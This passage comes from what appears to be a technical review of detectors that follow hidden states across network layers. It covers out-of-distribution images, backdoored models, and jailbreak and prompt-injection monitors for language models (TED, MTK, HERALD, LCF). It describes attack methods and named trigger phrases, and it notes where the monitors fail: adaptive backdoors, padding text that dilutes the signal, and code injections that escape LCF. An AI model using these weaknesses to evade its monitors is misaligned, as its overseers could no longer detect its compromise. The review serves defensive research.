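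The result was weaker on ViT-B-16, the only transformer in the experiments. The curve score had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.882 for the Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer alone. Using Mahalanobis distances instead of projections as the layer scores, combined in the same way, raised the curve method's AUROC to 0.888.

Separating Textures from the other three collections shows where these differences come from:

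| Network | Detector | Textures | Mean of other three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Curve of projections | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.930 |
| ViT-B-16 | Curve of projections | 0.911 | 0.854 | 0.868 |
| ViT-B-16 | Curve of Mahalanobis distances | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.888 |
| ViT-B-16 | Mahalanobis distance, penultimate layer | 0.875 | 0.885 | 0.882 |

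Without the Textures collection, the curve methods would be slightly behind on both networks. The early layers of an image network respond largely to edges and textures, which may be why including those layers helps so much on Textures. In one case study, Dadalto and colleagues looked at artificial honeycomb patterns, which a classifier can mistake for the real honeycombs in ImageNet. A detector based on the network's final outputs made 108 mistakes on these patterns, and the curve score made 20.

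The curve score had a broader advantage on two other networks, beating the best competing score by 0.047 on BiT-S-101 and by 0.056 on MobileNetV3-Large. On each network, it was ahead on three of the four collections.

These curves are short. Those for ResNet-50 have six points, one for each of four large blocks of layers and two for the final stages. When the researchers plotted a score for every convolutional layer, they considered the curves too noisy to use and proposed smoothing them with a polynomial filter, but they reported no detection results for the smoothed curves. The curves for ViT-B-16 have 15 points, closer to the number a language model would give, but the method did worse on this network, relative to competing methods, than on any other.

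### The same scores without the curve

A comparison on a fifth network, DenseNet-121, comes closer to testing the functional view, because Dadalto and colleagues kept the layer scores the same and changed only how they combined them. The alternatives included a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the normal examples, and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that it can separate from the rest in few splits.

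| Detector on DenseNet-121 | Textures | Mean of other three | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve score | 0.975 | 0.907 | 0.924 |
| Penultimate layer only | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| One-class SVM | 0.957 | 0.842 | 0.870 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.956 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Isolation forest | 0.953 | 0.823 | 0.856 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 0.756 | 0.801 |

(The paper's full results give 0.932 for the curve score on this network, with no explanation of the difference.)

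On Textures, every detector with access to all the layers beat the penultimate layer, whether or not it used the reference curve. On the other collections, the general-purpose detectors did much worse than the penultimate layer. The curve score did about as well as the penultimate layer, except on iNaturalist, where the penultimate layer was clearly better (0.952 against 0.928).

Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose detectors failed because the layer scores depend on one another in sequence. That is hard to reconcile with the Mahalanobis distance ranking last, since it was the only alternative designed to account for correlations. A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar images usually had low projections, and the curve score flags only low values. The other detectors also flag images with unusually high projections, which are probably very typical members of their class.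 A fairer comparison would have applied the same one-sided rule to the other detectors.

The experiment shows that a weighted sum of layer scores can beat some standard anomaly detectors, but not that the gain came from treating the scores as a curve. Later detectors still use the idea of a path through the layers but make little use of statistical methods for curves. The ones described below rely on ordinary PCA, an isolation forest or a few hand-designed measures of shape.

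### Neighbour ranks and backdoors

Backdoors offer a more specific reason to follow the whole path. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first designed an attack to defeat detectors that look for unusual hidden states. Its trigger works only on images from a chosen source class and takes a different form on each image. The attacker also trains the model on correctly labeled triggered images from other classes. The trigger alone then no longer makes a hidden state stand out.

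The attack still has to move the input's hidden state from one class to another somewhere in the network. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat. The picture's hidden state should be near those of other dogs in the early layers and near those of cats by the last layers. The hidden state of a real cat picture doesn't shift between classes in this way. Mo and colleagues built their detector, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), to look for this shift.

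TED needs a small set of clean images with known labels. At each layer it sorts them by their distance from the new input and finds the first one whose label matches the model's prediction. The position of that image in the list is the input's rank:

$$R_l(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = \hat y\}$$

Here $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest clean image at layer $l$, $y$ gives its true label, and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for the input. If the triggered dog image's nearest neighbours are dog, dog, dog, cat at the first layer; dog, dog, cat at the second; and cat at the third, its sequence of ranks is (4, 3, 1). A real cat image might give (2, 1, 1).

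The sequence of ranks is a layer curve. TED then fits an outlier detector, such as one based on PCA, to the sequences from clean inputs. Since every input has a rank at the same layers, PCA on these sequences is functional PCA without the smoothing. Differences in scale between layers also don't affect the ranks, because doubling all the distances at one layer leaves their order unchanged.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested TED on nine backdoor attacks against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With 20 clean images per class, TED had an AUROC of 0.9996 on the attack that Mo and colleagues designed, but averaged 0.870 over all nine attacks. The average fell to 0.830 with five images per class and 0.692 with two.

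TED has trouble with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries to keep triggered inputs close to normal ones inside the network. Its AUROC on two such attacks was 0.836 and 0.760 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Le and colleagues, which used 20 clean images per class. *TED-LaST* (2025) aims to make the method robust to attackers who distort the neighbour relations it relies on.

Le and colleagues also pointed out that a rank ignores distance. A hidden state far from all clean examples can still have a rank of 1 if the nearest one has the right label. TED++ therefore estimates a "tube" around the normal hidden states of the predicted class at each layer. If the input lies further from its nearest clean example of that class than the tube's radius, TED++ replaces its rank with the worst possible one. With 50 clean images in total, a rank of 1 would become 50.

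TED++ then fits PCA to the clean rank sequences and flags any input that the retained components reproduce badly. This is the residual $Q$ again. With five clean images per class, the average AUROC was:

| Dataset | TED | TED++ | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine attacks | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.888 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), nine attacks | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.837 |
| TinyImageNet, four attacks | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.821 |

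IBD-PSC, a rival method, amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same, without following the path through the layers. On TinyImageNet it beat TED++ on three of the four attacks, but its AUROC on the attack from Mo and colleagues was only 0.335, well below chance. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC on that attack was 0.485, close to chance, while TED++ had 0.998.

The plots from Le and colleagues show most clearly why a path might help. They show hidden states at four layers of a ResNet-18 under one of the backdoor attacks. The poisoned images start among the clean ones, then drift away, most of them leaving the tube, and finally return to the clean images of the target class. A monitor at the last layer would detect little of this, but one at the right middle layer might detect nearly all of it. The tests do not include a monitor that uses the same tube at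 a single layer.

TED and TED++ both follow the ranks from layer to layer, so the rise from 0.830 to 0.967 comes from a better measurement at each layer. However, on one of the nine CIFAR-10 attacks, which blends a faint pattern into the image, TED++ did worse than TED, with an AUROC of 0.921 compared with 0.992.

### From backdoors to jailbreaks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to language models in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Because there are no class labels to supply the neighbours, they used a fixed bank of harmless and openly harmful prompts. At each layer, their detector, MTK, records how highly harmless prompts rank among the new prompt's nearest neighbours. A harmless prompt should stay among harmless neighbours at every layer, while a jailbreak should start near the harmful request it was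 built from and move towards the harmless prompts in later layers, which helps it get past the model's refusal.

MTK fits an isolation forest to the rank sequences of harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It does need the openly harmful prompts in the bank, and Zhang and colleagues name AdvBench, a public collection, as a suitable source. They also made their test attacks from AdvBench, so those attacks may have been easier to detect than harmful requests on unfamiliar subjects would be.

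MTK had the best AUROC of eight defences in 31 of 40 combinations of four models and ten attacks. On Llama-2-7B, its AUROC averaged 0.94 over the ten attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, it detected 95% of jailbreaks. It also flagged only 2% of prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

A path could be harder to fake than a single hidden state, because an attacker has to keep it normal at every layer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew the detector and optimised their prompts against it. HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states at selected layers with a direction associated with refusal, caught almost none of these attacks, while MTK caught 85% on Vicuna-7B. The two detectors also differ in what they measure at each layer, so MTK's advantage may not come from the path alone. An isolation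 forest worked well here but badly on Dadalto and colleagues' projections, which again suggests that the choice of layer score matters a great deal.

The TED, TED++ and MTK papers share a co-author, Leo Yu Zhang of Griffith University, so they are not three independent discoveries. Two other jailbreak monitors, *What Intermediate Layers Know* and *TrajGuard*, also use "trajectories", but their curves run over tokens rather than network depth, so they provide little evidence either way.

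### A harm curve for language models

HERALD, a detector for harmful prompts, makes the most direct use of curve shape in a language model. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, start with prompts that people have labelled harmful or safe. At each layer they use linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, to find a "harm direction" in the hidden states of the last token:

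$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\bigl(\mu_l^{\text{harm}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}\bigr)$$

The two averages $\mu$ are those of the harmful and safe prompts, and $S_l$ describes how much hidden states vary within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of $S_l$ gives more weight to directions in which the groups differ and their members vary little. Estimating $S_l$ for thousands of dimensions is difficult, so the detector uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards equal, independent variation in every direction. Without shrinkage, its average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3% to 61.3%. F1 combines the detection rate $r$ with the precision $p$, the share of alarms that are genuine, as $2pr/(p+r)$. If a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and 60% of its alarms are genuine, its F1 is 72%.

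The score at each layer is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the harm direction. For a typical harmful prompt on the Llama model, this score stays near zero for about the first eight layers, climbs through the middle ones and ends at 0.4 or more. Safe prompts usually give flat or wavering curves. Mohammad and Bayazıt offer a proposition to explain the climb, but it assumes that the average score of harmful prompts increases with depth, so the evidence for the climb comes from the measurements.

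HERALD reduces each curve to seven features. The example below uses two invented five-layer curves, A = (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and B = (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4), with an onset threshold of 0.15. HERALD's actual threshold is the 90th percentile of the training scores.

| Feature | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total rise from first layer to last | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.12 |
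| Curvature (average size of the second difference) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Monotonicity (share of steps that go up) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Onset layer (first layer above the threshold) | 3 | 5 |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A detector at the last layer could not tell these curves apart, but they differ in the other features. A neural network with 288 parameters uses all seven features to predict whether the prompt is harmful. Because the network learns from labelled examples, HERALD is a classifier of curves rather than an anomaly detector.

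### How HERALD compares

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four language models. They report F1 averaged over the harmful and safe classes. Two baselines also used hidden states from the same models: a linear classifier on the embeddings, and a classifier on differences between hidden states at fixed layers. According to the abstract, HERALD led such methods by 2.3 to 4.1 points, but by the average scores in the paper, it led the better baseline by 2.8 to 4.6 points.

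HERALD did best on OLMo2-7B, where it averaged 89.3%. The best separate guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, averaged 87.8%. On the other three language models, HERALD's average was below the best guard's. The four guards, labelled A to D in the main results and named in an appendix, are an Aegis safety model, MD-Judge, ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 3.

The guards were clearly better on two benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 beat HERALD on OLMo2-7B by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 on OpenAI Moderation, although one passage in the paper gives both losses as two to four points. Llama Guard 3 also led by 0.7 points on HarmBench. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation contain more harm that depends on context and fits no single direction. The curves for social stereotypes support this, since they rise late and irregularly.

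The best results came on WildJailbreak, where HERALD on OLMo2-7B reached 98.4% and the best guard reached 96.9%. The text says HERALD beat every guard with all four language models, but according to the figures it did so only with OLMo2-7B. WildJailbreak also shares a source of prompts with the training data. On 412 WildJailbreak prompts chosen to differ from the training set in wording and attack method, HERALD's lead over the best guard shrank to 0.9 points, with 95.7% against 94.8%.

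Training on one benchmark and testing on another is stricter. A version trained only on Aegis scored 88.6% on HarmBench with OLMo2-7B, compared with 97.4% for the usual version. The embedding classifier fell from 93.8% to 82.4%, so the curve features dropped less, but still by a lot. An attacker can also dilute the last token's hidden state by adding harmless text after the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, 200 extra tokens reduced HERALD's F1 on WildGuardMix from 86.3% to 81.5%. Using only the highest score across layers was more robust, at 83.8%, even though it discards most of the curve's shape.

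### How much the shape adds

The ablations are more informative about the curve than the baselines are, because they change one part of the detector at a time, while the baselines differ from HERALD in several ways. The ablations start from the same harm directions and differ in how much of the curve the detector uses. The first three columns give average F1, and the last gives F1 on WildJailbreak with OLMo2-7B.

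| What the classifier uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's score only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best single layer's score | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| All layer scores, no shape features | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| All layer scores, read in order by a GRU | 85.7 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 97.8 |
| HERALD's seven features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 98.4 |

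A GRU is a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time. Mohammad and Bayazıt chose the best single layer using validation data and treated differences of at least 0.5 points as statistically significant.

On average, a classifier given the scores from all layers did no better than one given only the best layer's score. A classifier given the seven features beat the raw scores by 0.9 to 1.3 points and the best single layer by 0.8 to 1.3. This is the best evidence here that the shape of the path carries extra information. The effect is small, and one score at one layer already gives most of HERALD's accuracy. The advantage over a single layer was larger on WildJailbreak, at 1.9 points.

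The raw-score comparison may not be fair. The paper reports that the raw-score classifier has 288 parameters, the same as HERALD's, but a classifier with 32 inputs and HERALD's 32 hidden units would need more than 1,000. Either the hidden layer was smaller, which might have hurt the raw-score classifier's performance, or the count is wrong. The type of classifier mattered about as much as the features. Replacing HERALD's small network with logistic regression, while keeping all seven features, reduced the average on OLMo2-7B to 88.4%, the same as for the raw scores.

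In a control that used a random direction at every layer instead of the harm directions, the average on OLMo2-7B was still 79.9%. The harm directions therefore added 9.4 points, far more than the 1.5-point difference between the full set of features and the last layer's score.

Mohammad and Bayazıt single out the onset layer as the most useful shape feature, but their tables give different estimates of how much it helps. When they added the features one at a time, adding the onset features raised the average on OLMo2-7B from 89.1% to 89.3%. When they removed the onset layer from the complete set, the average fell to 88.4%. The two versions without the onset layer should score nearly the same (the second may still include the value at onset, which should if anything help), yet they differ by 0.7 points. The same gap appears on the other two models. The onset layer thus contributes somewhere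 between 0.2 and 0.9 points to the average, and at the lower end its contribution would not count as significant.

The measured onsets also do not quite fit the explanation for why the curve helps with jailbreaks. According to Mohammad and Bayazıt, jailbreaks conceal their intent at first and the model detects it gradually over the layers, which should produce a late onset. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average onset was at layer 7.4 for jailbreaks and layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests. The harm directions may partly be picking up the style of jailbreak prompts, such as elaborate role play, which early layers could detect before later ones identify the user's intent. If so, the onset layer, which measures phase, would detect familiar kinds of jailbreak well but be less reliable for a new kind that reads like an ordinary request.

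An intervention experiment gives some evidence that the curve tracks something the model uses. On 200 jailbreak prompts that the models usually refused, Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction from the hidden state at the layer where the curve rose most steeply, typically layer 14 to 18. This lowered the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered the rate only to 89.0% and 88.0%, respectively. The curve is therefore steepest at a depth that matters for refusal, but a probe at that depth could use this fact without the rest of the curve.

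## The case for using every layer without treating them as a curve

HERALD got most of its accuracy from a single layer, but Mohammad and Bayazıt needed labelled prompts to find that layer. An operator who has only normal inputs has little basis for choosing one, and the best layer may change from one model or attack to the next. The second view is that operators can avoid this choice by measuring every layer and combining the scores with ordinary multivariate statistics that ignore the order of the layers.

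Min and colleagues make the fullest case for this view with their monitor, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF). They measured how well each layer alone could distinguish prompts containing a backdoor trigger from clean ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the best layer was in the last third of the network for 11 of 14 backdoors. On Llama-3-8B, it was in the middle third for seven, the last third for four and the first third for three. Most jailbreaks stood out in the first few layers. A monitor at one fixed depth would probably miss some of these attacks.

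### From displacements to one score

LCF runs once per prompt, before the model generates the first token of its reply. At each layer, it takes the displacement $\delta_l$ of the prompt's last token and calculates how far this is from the average displacement $\mu_l$ of clean prompts, dividing each coordinate $i$ by its standard deviation:

$$s_l = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_{l,i} - \mu_{l,i}}{\sigma_{l,i}}\right)^2}$$

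The division gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary on clean prompts. Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of attacks in those coordinates. They also compared 16 measurements on Llama-3-8B, including attention entropy and hidden-state size, and found that displacement separated triggered from clean prompts best on average.

A typical clean prompt scores about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ at every layer, because Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates per hidden state and the squared scaled deviation in each averages about 1. LCF therefore standardises the scores at each layer, which turns $s_l$ into a z-score, $z_l$. Z-scores of −3 and +3 count equally, so the monitor can also flag a prompt whose displacements are unusually close to the average.

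The last step combines the z-scores into a second Mahalanobis distance, this time across layers:

$$D = \sqrt{z^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} z}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the z-scores vary together on clean prompts. Since 200 prompts give only a rough estimate, LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the raw estimate $S$ with a matrix in which all layers are independent:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

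where $m$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a formula sets $\rho$ from the data, with more shrinkage when $S$ is less reliable.

In the earlier example of two layers with a correlation of 0.9, an input that scored +1 and −1 was about 4.5 standard deviations from normal. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.72 and the distance falls to 2.7. Shrinkage protects the monitor from correlations that arose by chance, but also makes it less sensitive to unusual combinations of scores.

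If we shuffle the layers after computing the displacements, $D$ stays the same. The order matters only for deciding which hidden states to subtract from each other. LCF does not assume that neighbouring layers have similar scores, although it will capture any correlation between them in the clean prompts.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 clean prompts in turn, re-estimate $\hat\Sigma$ from the other 199, and score the one they left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed. Scoring every prompt with a matrix fitted to all 200 would make these prompts look more normal than new clean prompts, and the threshold would be too low.

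### Backdoors in four models

The main test used BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark. Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to insult the user or refuse a harmless request whenever a trigger appeared. They used seven kinds of attack, with triggers such as the made-up word "BadMagic", the opening phrase "Discussing OpenAI", or a whole question rewritten in archaic English. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and attack, each with about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

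LCF let through an average of 0.9% of triggered prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. The headline averages are 4.2% on Llama-3-8B and 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B, but each leaves out one combination, on which LCF missed 77% and 77.5% of triggered prompts, respectively. Including these combinations raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%.

Both exclusions involve the same attack, which inserts one of several triggers at random, and the same behaviour, insulting the user. Min and colleagues say they excluded these two fine-tuned models because both also insulted the user on clean prompts, so the backdoor was not hidden. That seems fair for measuring how well LCF finds hidden backdoors, since ordinary testing should expose a model that insults people without a trigger. It is less reassuring for an operator who hopes the monitor will catch what testing missed.

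Two failures on Llama-3-8B have no such excuse. LCF missed 30% of the prompts for one refusal backdoor and 12% for another.

The strongest competing defence was CleanGen, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a trusted clean model. It reduced attack success to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, better than LCF, but only to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B. It also needs the trusted model and twice the memory.

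LCF's average false-positive rate on the backdoored models ranged from about 12% to 16%, against the target of 10%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation with only 200 calibration prompts. But random variation should push the rate below the target about as often as above it, and the rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 combinations. Tests on the same model may share error, so this is weaker evidence than 53 independent results. The leave-one-out step may be part of the cause, because it re-estimates only $\hat\Sigma$. The means and standard deviations of the displacements still come from all 200 prompts, including the one left out, which makes that prompt look slightly too normal.

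### What the other layers add

Min and colleagues also tested a version of the monitor that uses only the third layer from the end, with the same calibration prompts. These averages include all 14 combinations for each model:

| Model | Attack success: one layer | Attack success: all layers | False positives: one layer | False positives: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
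| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Over all 56 combinations, attack success averages 4.5% when the monitor uses every layer and about 8% when it uses one, but almost all of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-7B. On the other three models, the averages are 5.6% and 6.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, the single layer was better on both measures. On Qwen2.5-14B, the all-layer monitor missed slightly fewer attacks but flagged many more clean prompts, so the single layer might have done better at an equal false-positive rate.

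The result on Qwen2.5-7B is still a serious warning about relying on one layer. The single-layer monitor missed 70% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor, 48% for another and 34% for a third, while LCF missed at most 7% for any backdoor on this model. Min and colleagues say the single layer failed where the signal was in the middle of the network, but their measurements do not quite fit this. The monitor used layer 25, and the best layers for the three worst failures were 18, 23 and 23, all in the last third of the network by their division and two of them only two layers from the monitored one.

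On Llama-3-8B, using every layer sometimes worked worse than using one. For the two refusal backdoors that LCF had trouble with, the single layer missed 0.5% and 1% of the prompts, while LCF missed 30% and 12%. On a third refusal backdoor, the single layer missed 41.5% and LCF missed 5.5%.

A simplified calculation shows why either a single-layer or a 48-layer monitor can detect more attacks, depending on how many layers the attacks affect. Suppose that the z-scores of clean prompts are independent and normally distributed, and the false-positive rate is 10%. With one layer, an attack that shifts the score by about 1.6 standard deviations has an even chance of detection. With 48 layers, the squared distance for a clean prompt averages 48 and exceeds 60.9 in 10% of cases. An attack that affects only one layer must now shift its score by about 3.6 standard deviations to have roughly the same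 chance of detection, because the other 47 layers add random variation to the distance. But if an attack shifts every layer by 0.6 standard deviations, the 48-layer monitor detects it about 61% of the time, compared with about 16% for a single-layer monitor.

Using every layer therefore helps most when an attack leaves small traces at many depths or when nobody knows which layers to check. If the trace is at one known depth, the other layers mainly add noise. The comparison also used a single layer whose position was fixed in advance. Choosing the best layer for each model would have given a stronger baseline.

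Measuring across all layers also made LCF harder to evade when Min and colleagues trained backdoors specifically to lower its score, although some still evaded detection when the training pressure was strong enough.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

For the jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues used the original models without backdoors and again calibrated LCF on clean instructions. They tested three kinds of jailbreak. DAN prompts instruct the model to act as an AI without rules. GCG prompts end in apparent gibberish that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals. The third kind requests harmful content as part of a "creative exercise". They also tested harmful requests with no jailbreak.

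| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Creative exercise | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3-8B, LCF evidently responds more to how a jailbreak frames its request than to the harmful content. It is less clear that LCF detects jailbreaks specifically. It only measures how unusual a prompt is, and a long role-play script looks quite unlike the ordinary instructions used for calibration. LCF might therefore flag harmless role-play too, but the comparison doesn't include any.

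The prompt-injection tests used BIPIA, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions about an email or a piece of code. Each of the 100 examples per setting has a clean version, a version with an inserted instruction to do an unrelated task, and a version with an instruction to insert malicious code. LCF caught every unrelated-task injection on all four models. It also caught every malicious-code injection in the emails, but in the programming questions it caught only 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Code is out of place in an email but normal in a programming question. In one such question, the injection lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 4.24 to 3.65, below the threshold of 5.57.

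In the examples that Min and colleagues print, the inserted text starts with a label in capitals, such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION", which a real attacker could leave out. They checked whether length could explain the higher scores and found that longer insertions raised the score less than shorter ones. That rules out a simple length effect, but every attack still adds text that its clean version lacks, so adding a harmless sentence in the same place would have been a better control.

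These tests also needed new calibration data, because clean instructions did not work for calibrating on emails or programming questions. LCF instead used 80 clean examples from the same setting and tested on the remaining 20, repeating this until every example had been tested. The procedure carries over between settings, but the threshold and the definition of normal change, even though Min and colleagues describe the monitor as covering all three threats with a single threshold. An assistant that handles emails, code and conversation would need either separate calibrations or one broad calibration set. A broad set would count more variation as normal, so the monitor might miss some attacks.

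For LCF to be useful, displacement must also differ between good and bad cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the score barely distinguished questions that a model answered wrongly from those it answered correctly, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. This is unsurprising, because a question that exposes a gap in the model's knowledge need not be unusual. The z-scores of wrongly answered questions did vary more from layer to layer on Llama-3-8B, but the difference was not clear on Qwen2.5-7B and was absent on Gemma-2-9B.

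### How much labels would help

Min and colleagues also used the z-scores as input to classifiers. On Llama-3-8B, they trained several classifiers on labelled examples of all but one backdoor attack and tested them on the one left out. The best, a small neural network, missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for LCF. The comparison omits the classifier's false-positive rate, so the real gain is uncertain. The network received the scores as a plain list, so its success on unfamiliar attacks is some evidence that the scores are informative without any measure of shape, although the test did not include a version with shape features.

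Three other classifiers gave the most weight to the third layer from the end. One of them, a gradient-boosted set of decision trees, put 58% of its weight there. Min and colleagues take this as confirmation that LCF measures the right signal. The result could equally support monitoring only that layer, which did about as well as LCF on this model.

LCF detected jailbreaks less accurately on average than LLMScan, which trains a separate neural network for each model and attack. LLMScan skips each layer in turn and records how the model's first output token would change. It also replaces the prompt's tokens one by one and records the effect on attention. LLMScan's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model and type of prompt. LCF's was lower by an average of 0.16 on Llama-3-8B, 0.09 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.06 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. The largest gap was for harmful requests without a jailbreak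 on Llama-3-8B, where LLMScan scored 0.986 and LCF 0.647.

The information needed to recognise a harmful request is thus available inside Llama-3-8B, but LCF does not capture much of it. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to labels, because LLMScan also takes different measurements. LLMScan's test was easy because it used the same attack types as the training data, and it included only 15 DAN prompts (30% of 50). LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while LCF needs only the run that produces the answer.

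### Averaging the hidden states

LCF scores each layer and then combines the scores. An older alternative is to combine the hidden states first. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to text classifiers based on BERT and two similar models. Its detector averages an input's hidden states over all layers, without weighting, and measures how central that average is among training examples of the predicted class. A year later, Colombo and others from the group proposed treating layer scores as a curve.

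The detector measures centrality with a form of data depth for points instead of curves. It picks many random directions and, along each, finds the share of training examples on either side of the new input. It keeps the smaller share in each direction and averages these shares. If the split is 10% to 90% in one direction and 45% to 55% in another, the depth over those two directions is (0.10 + 0.45)/2 = 0.275. An input in the middle of the training data would score close to 0.5, and one far outside it would score close to 0.

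Colombo and colleagues compared ways of using the layers over 1,440 combinations of models, datasets, random seeds and stages of training:

| Hidden states used | AUROC with data depth | AUROC with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| All layers, joined into one long vector | 0.961 | 0.904 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.970 | 0.812 |

With data depth, averaging the layers worked better than using only the last one, even though averaging ignores their order. With the Mahalanobis distance, averaging made performance much worse. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged hidden states fit a normal distribution poorly, which would harm the Mahalanobis distance but not data depth, but they did not test this directly. The best method also varied with the training data. For a classifier of question types, the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer had an AUROC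 of 0.990, compared with 0.976 for data depth with averaging.

Averaging hidden states gives more weight to what earlier layers add than to what later layers add. In the toy network from earlier, the states after the two layers are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Their average is (4.5, 6), which equals the starting vector plus all of the first layer's contribution and half of the second's. With $L$ layers, the first contribution counts in full and the last counts only $1/L$. (This is only approximately true for BERT, which rescales its hidden states after each addition.) Averaging would therefore dilute an anomaly that appears only near the end of the network.

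### Choosing a few layers

If some layers mostly add noise, a monitor could leave them out. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose layers without examples of abnormal inputs. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. At each layer, they calculated how confidently the model matched the image to one of the known class names, then averaged this confidence over a set of layers $C$ that always included the last layer.

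Their selection rule divides the range of possible averages into bins, finds the share $p_b$ of normal images in each bin, and chooses the set with the lowest entropy:

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

If all normal images fall in one bin, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two bins, it is 0.69. Low entropy means that normal images have similar scores, which should make abnormal ones easier to spot. It doesn't guarantee this, because a layer that gave every image the same score would also have zero entropy and would detect nothing.

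Using the chosen layers instead of the last layer reduced the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed from 42.3% to 30.7%, with ImageNet as the normal data and a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. Most of the improvement came from Textures, where the share missed fell from 57.3% to 25.5%. On SUN, one of the collections of scenes, it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Dadalto and colleagues' curve score also improved most on Textures, so the benefit of earlier layers for images may have more to do with surface detail than with how a detector combines layers.

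Three to six layers usually worked best in these experiments, and adding more layers often made detection worse. LCF uses up to 48 layers, but its covariance matrix can partly discount redundant or noisy layers, which a plain average cannot do. The benefit also depended on the model. A larger version of CLIP improved by less than 0.1 percentage points, and image classifiers trained with ordinary labels barely improved.

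The results of Meza De la Jara and colleagues support combining layers, but give little reason to think that normal data alone can identify the best ones. For most models, no intermediate layer was much better on its own than the last one. The best sets of layers were similar across different kinds of unfamiliar images but changed with the normal dataset, so an operator could not simply copy a published choice. Random sets did about as well on average as those with the lowest entropy, although the random sets' results varied more.

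### Factorising each layer

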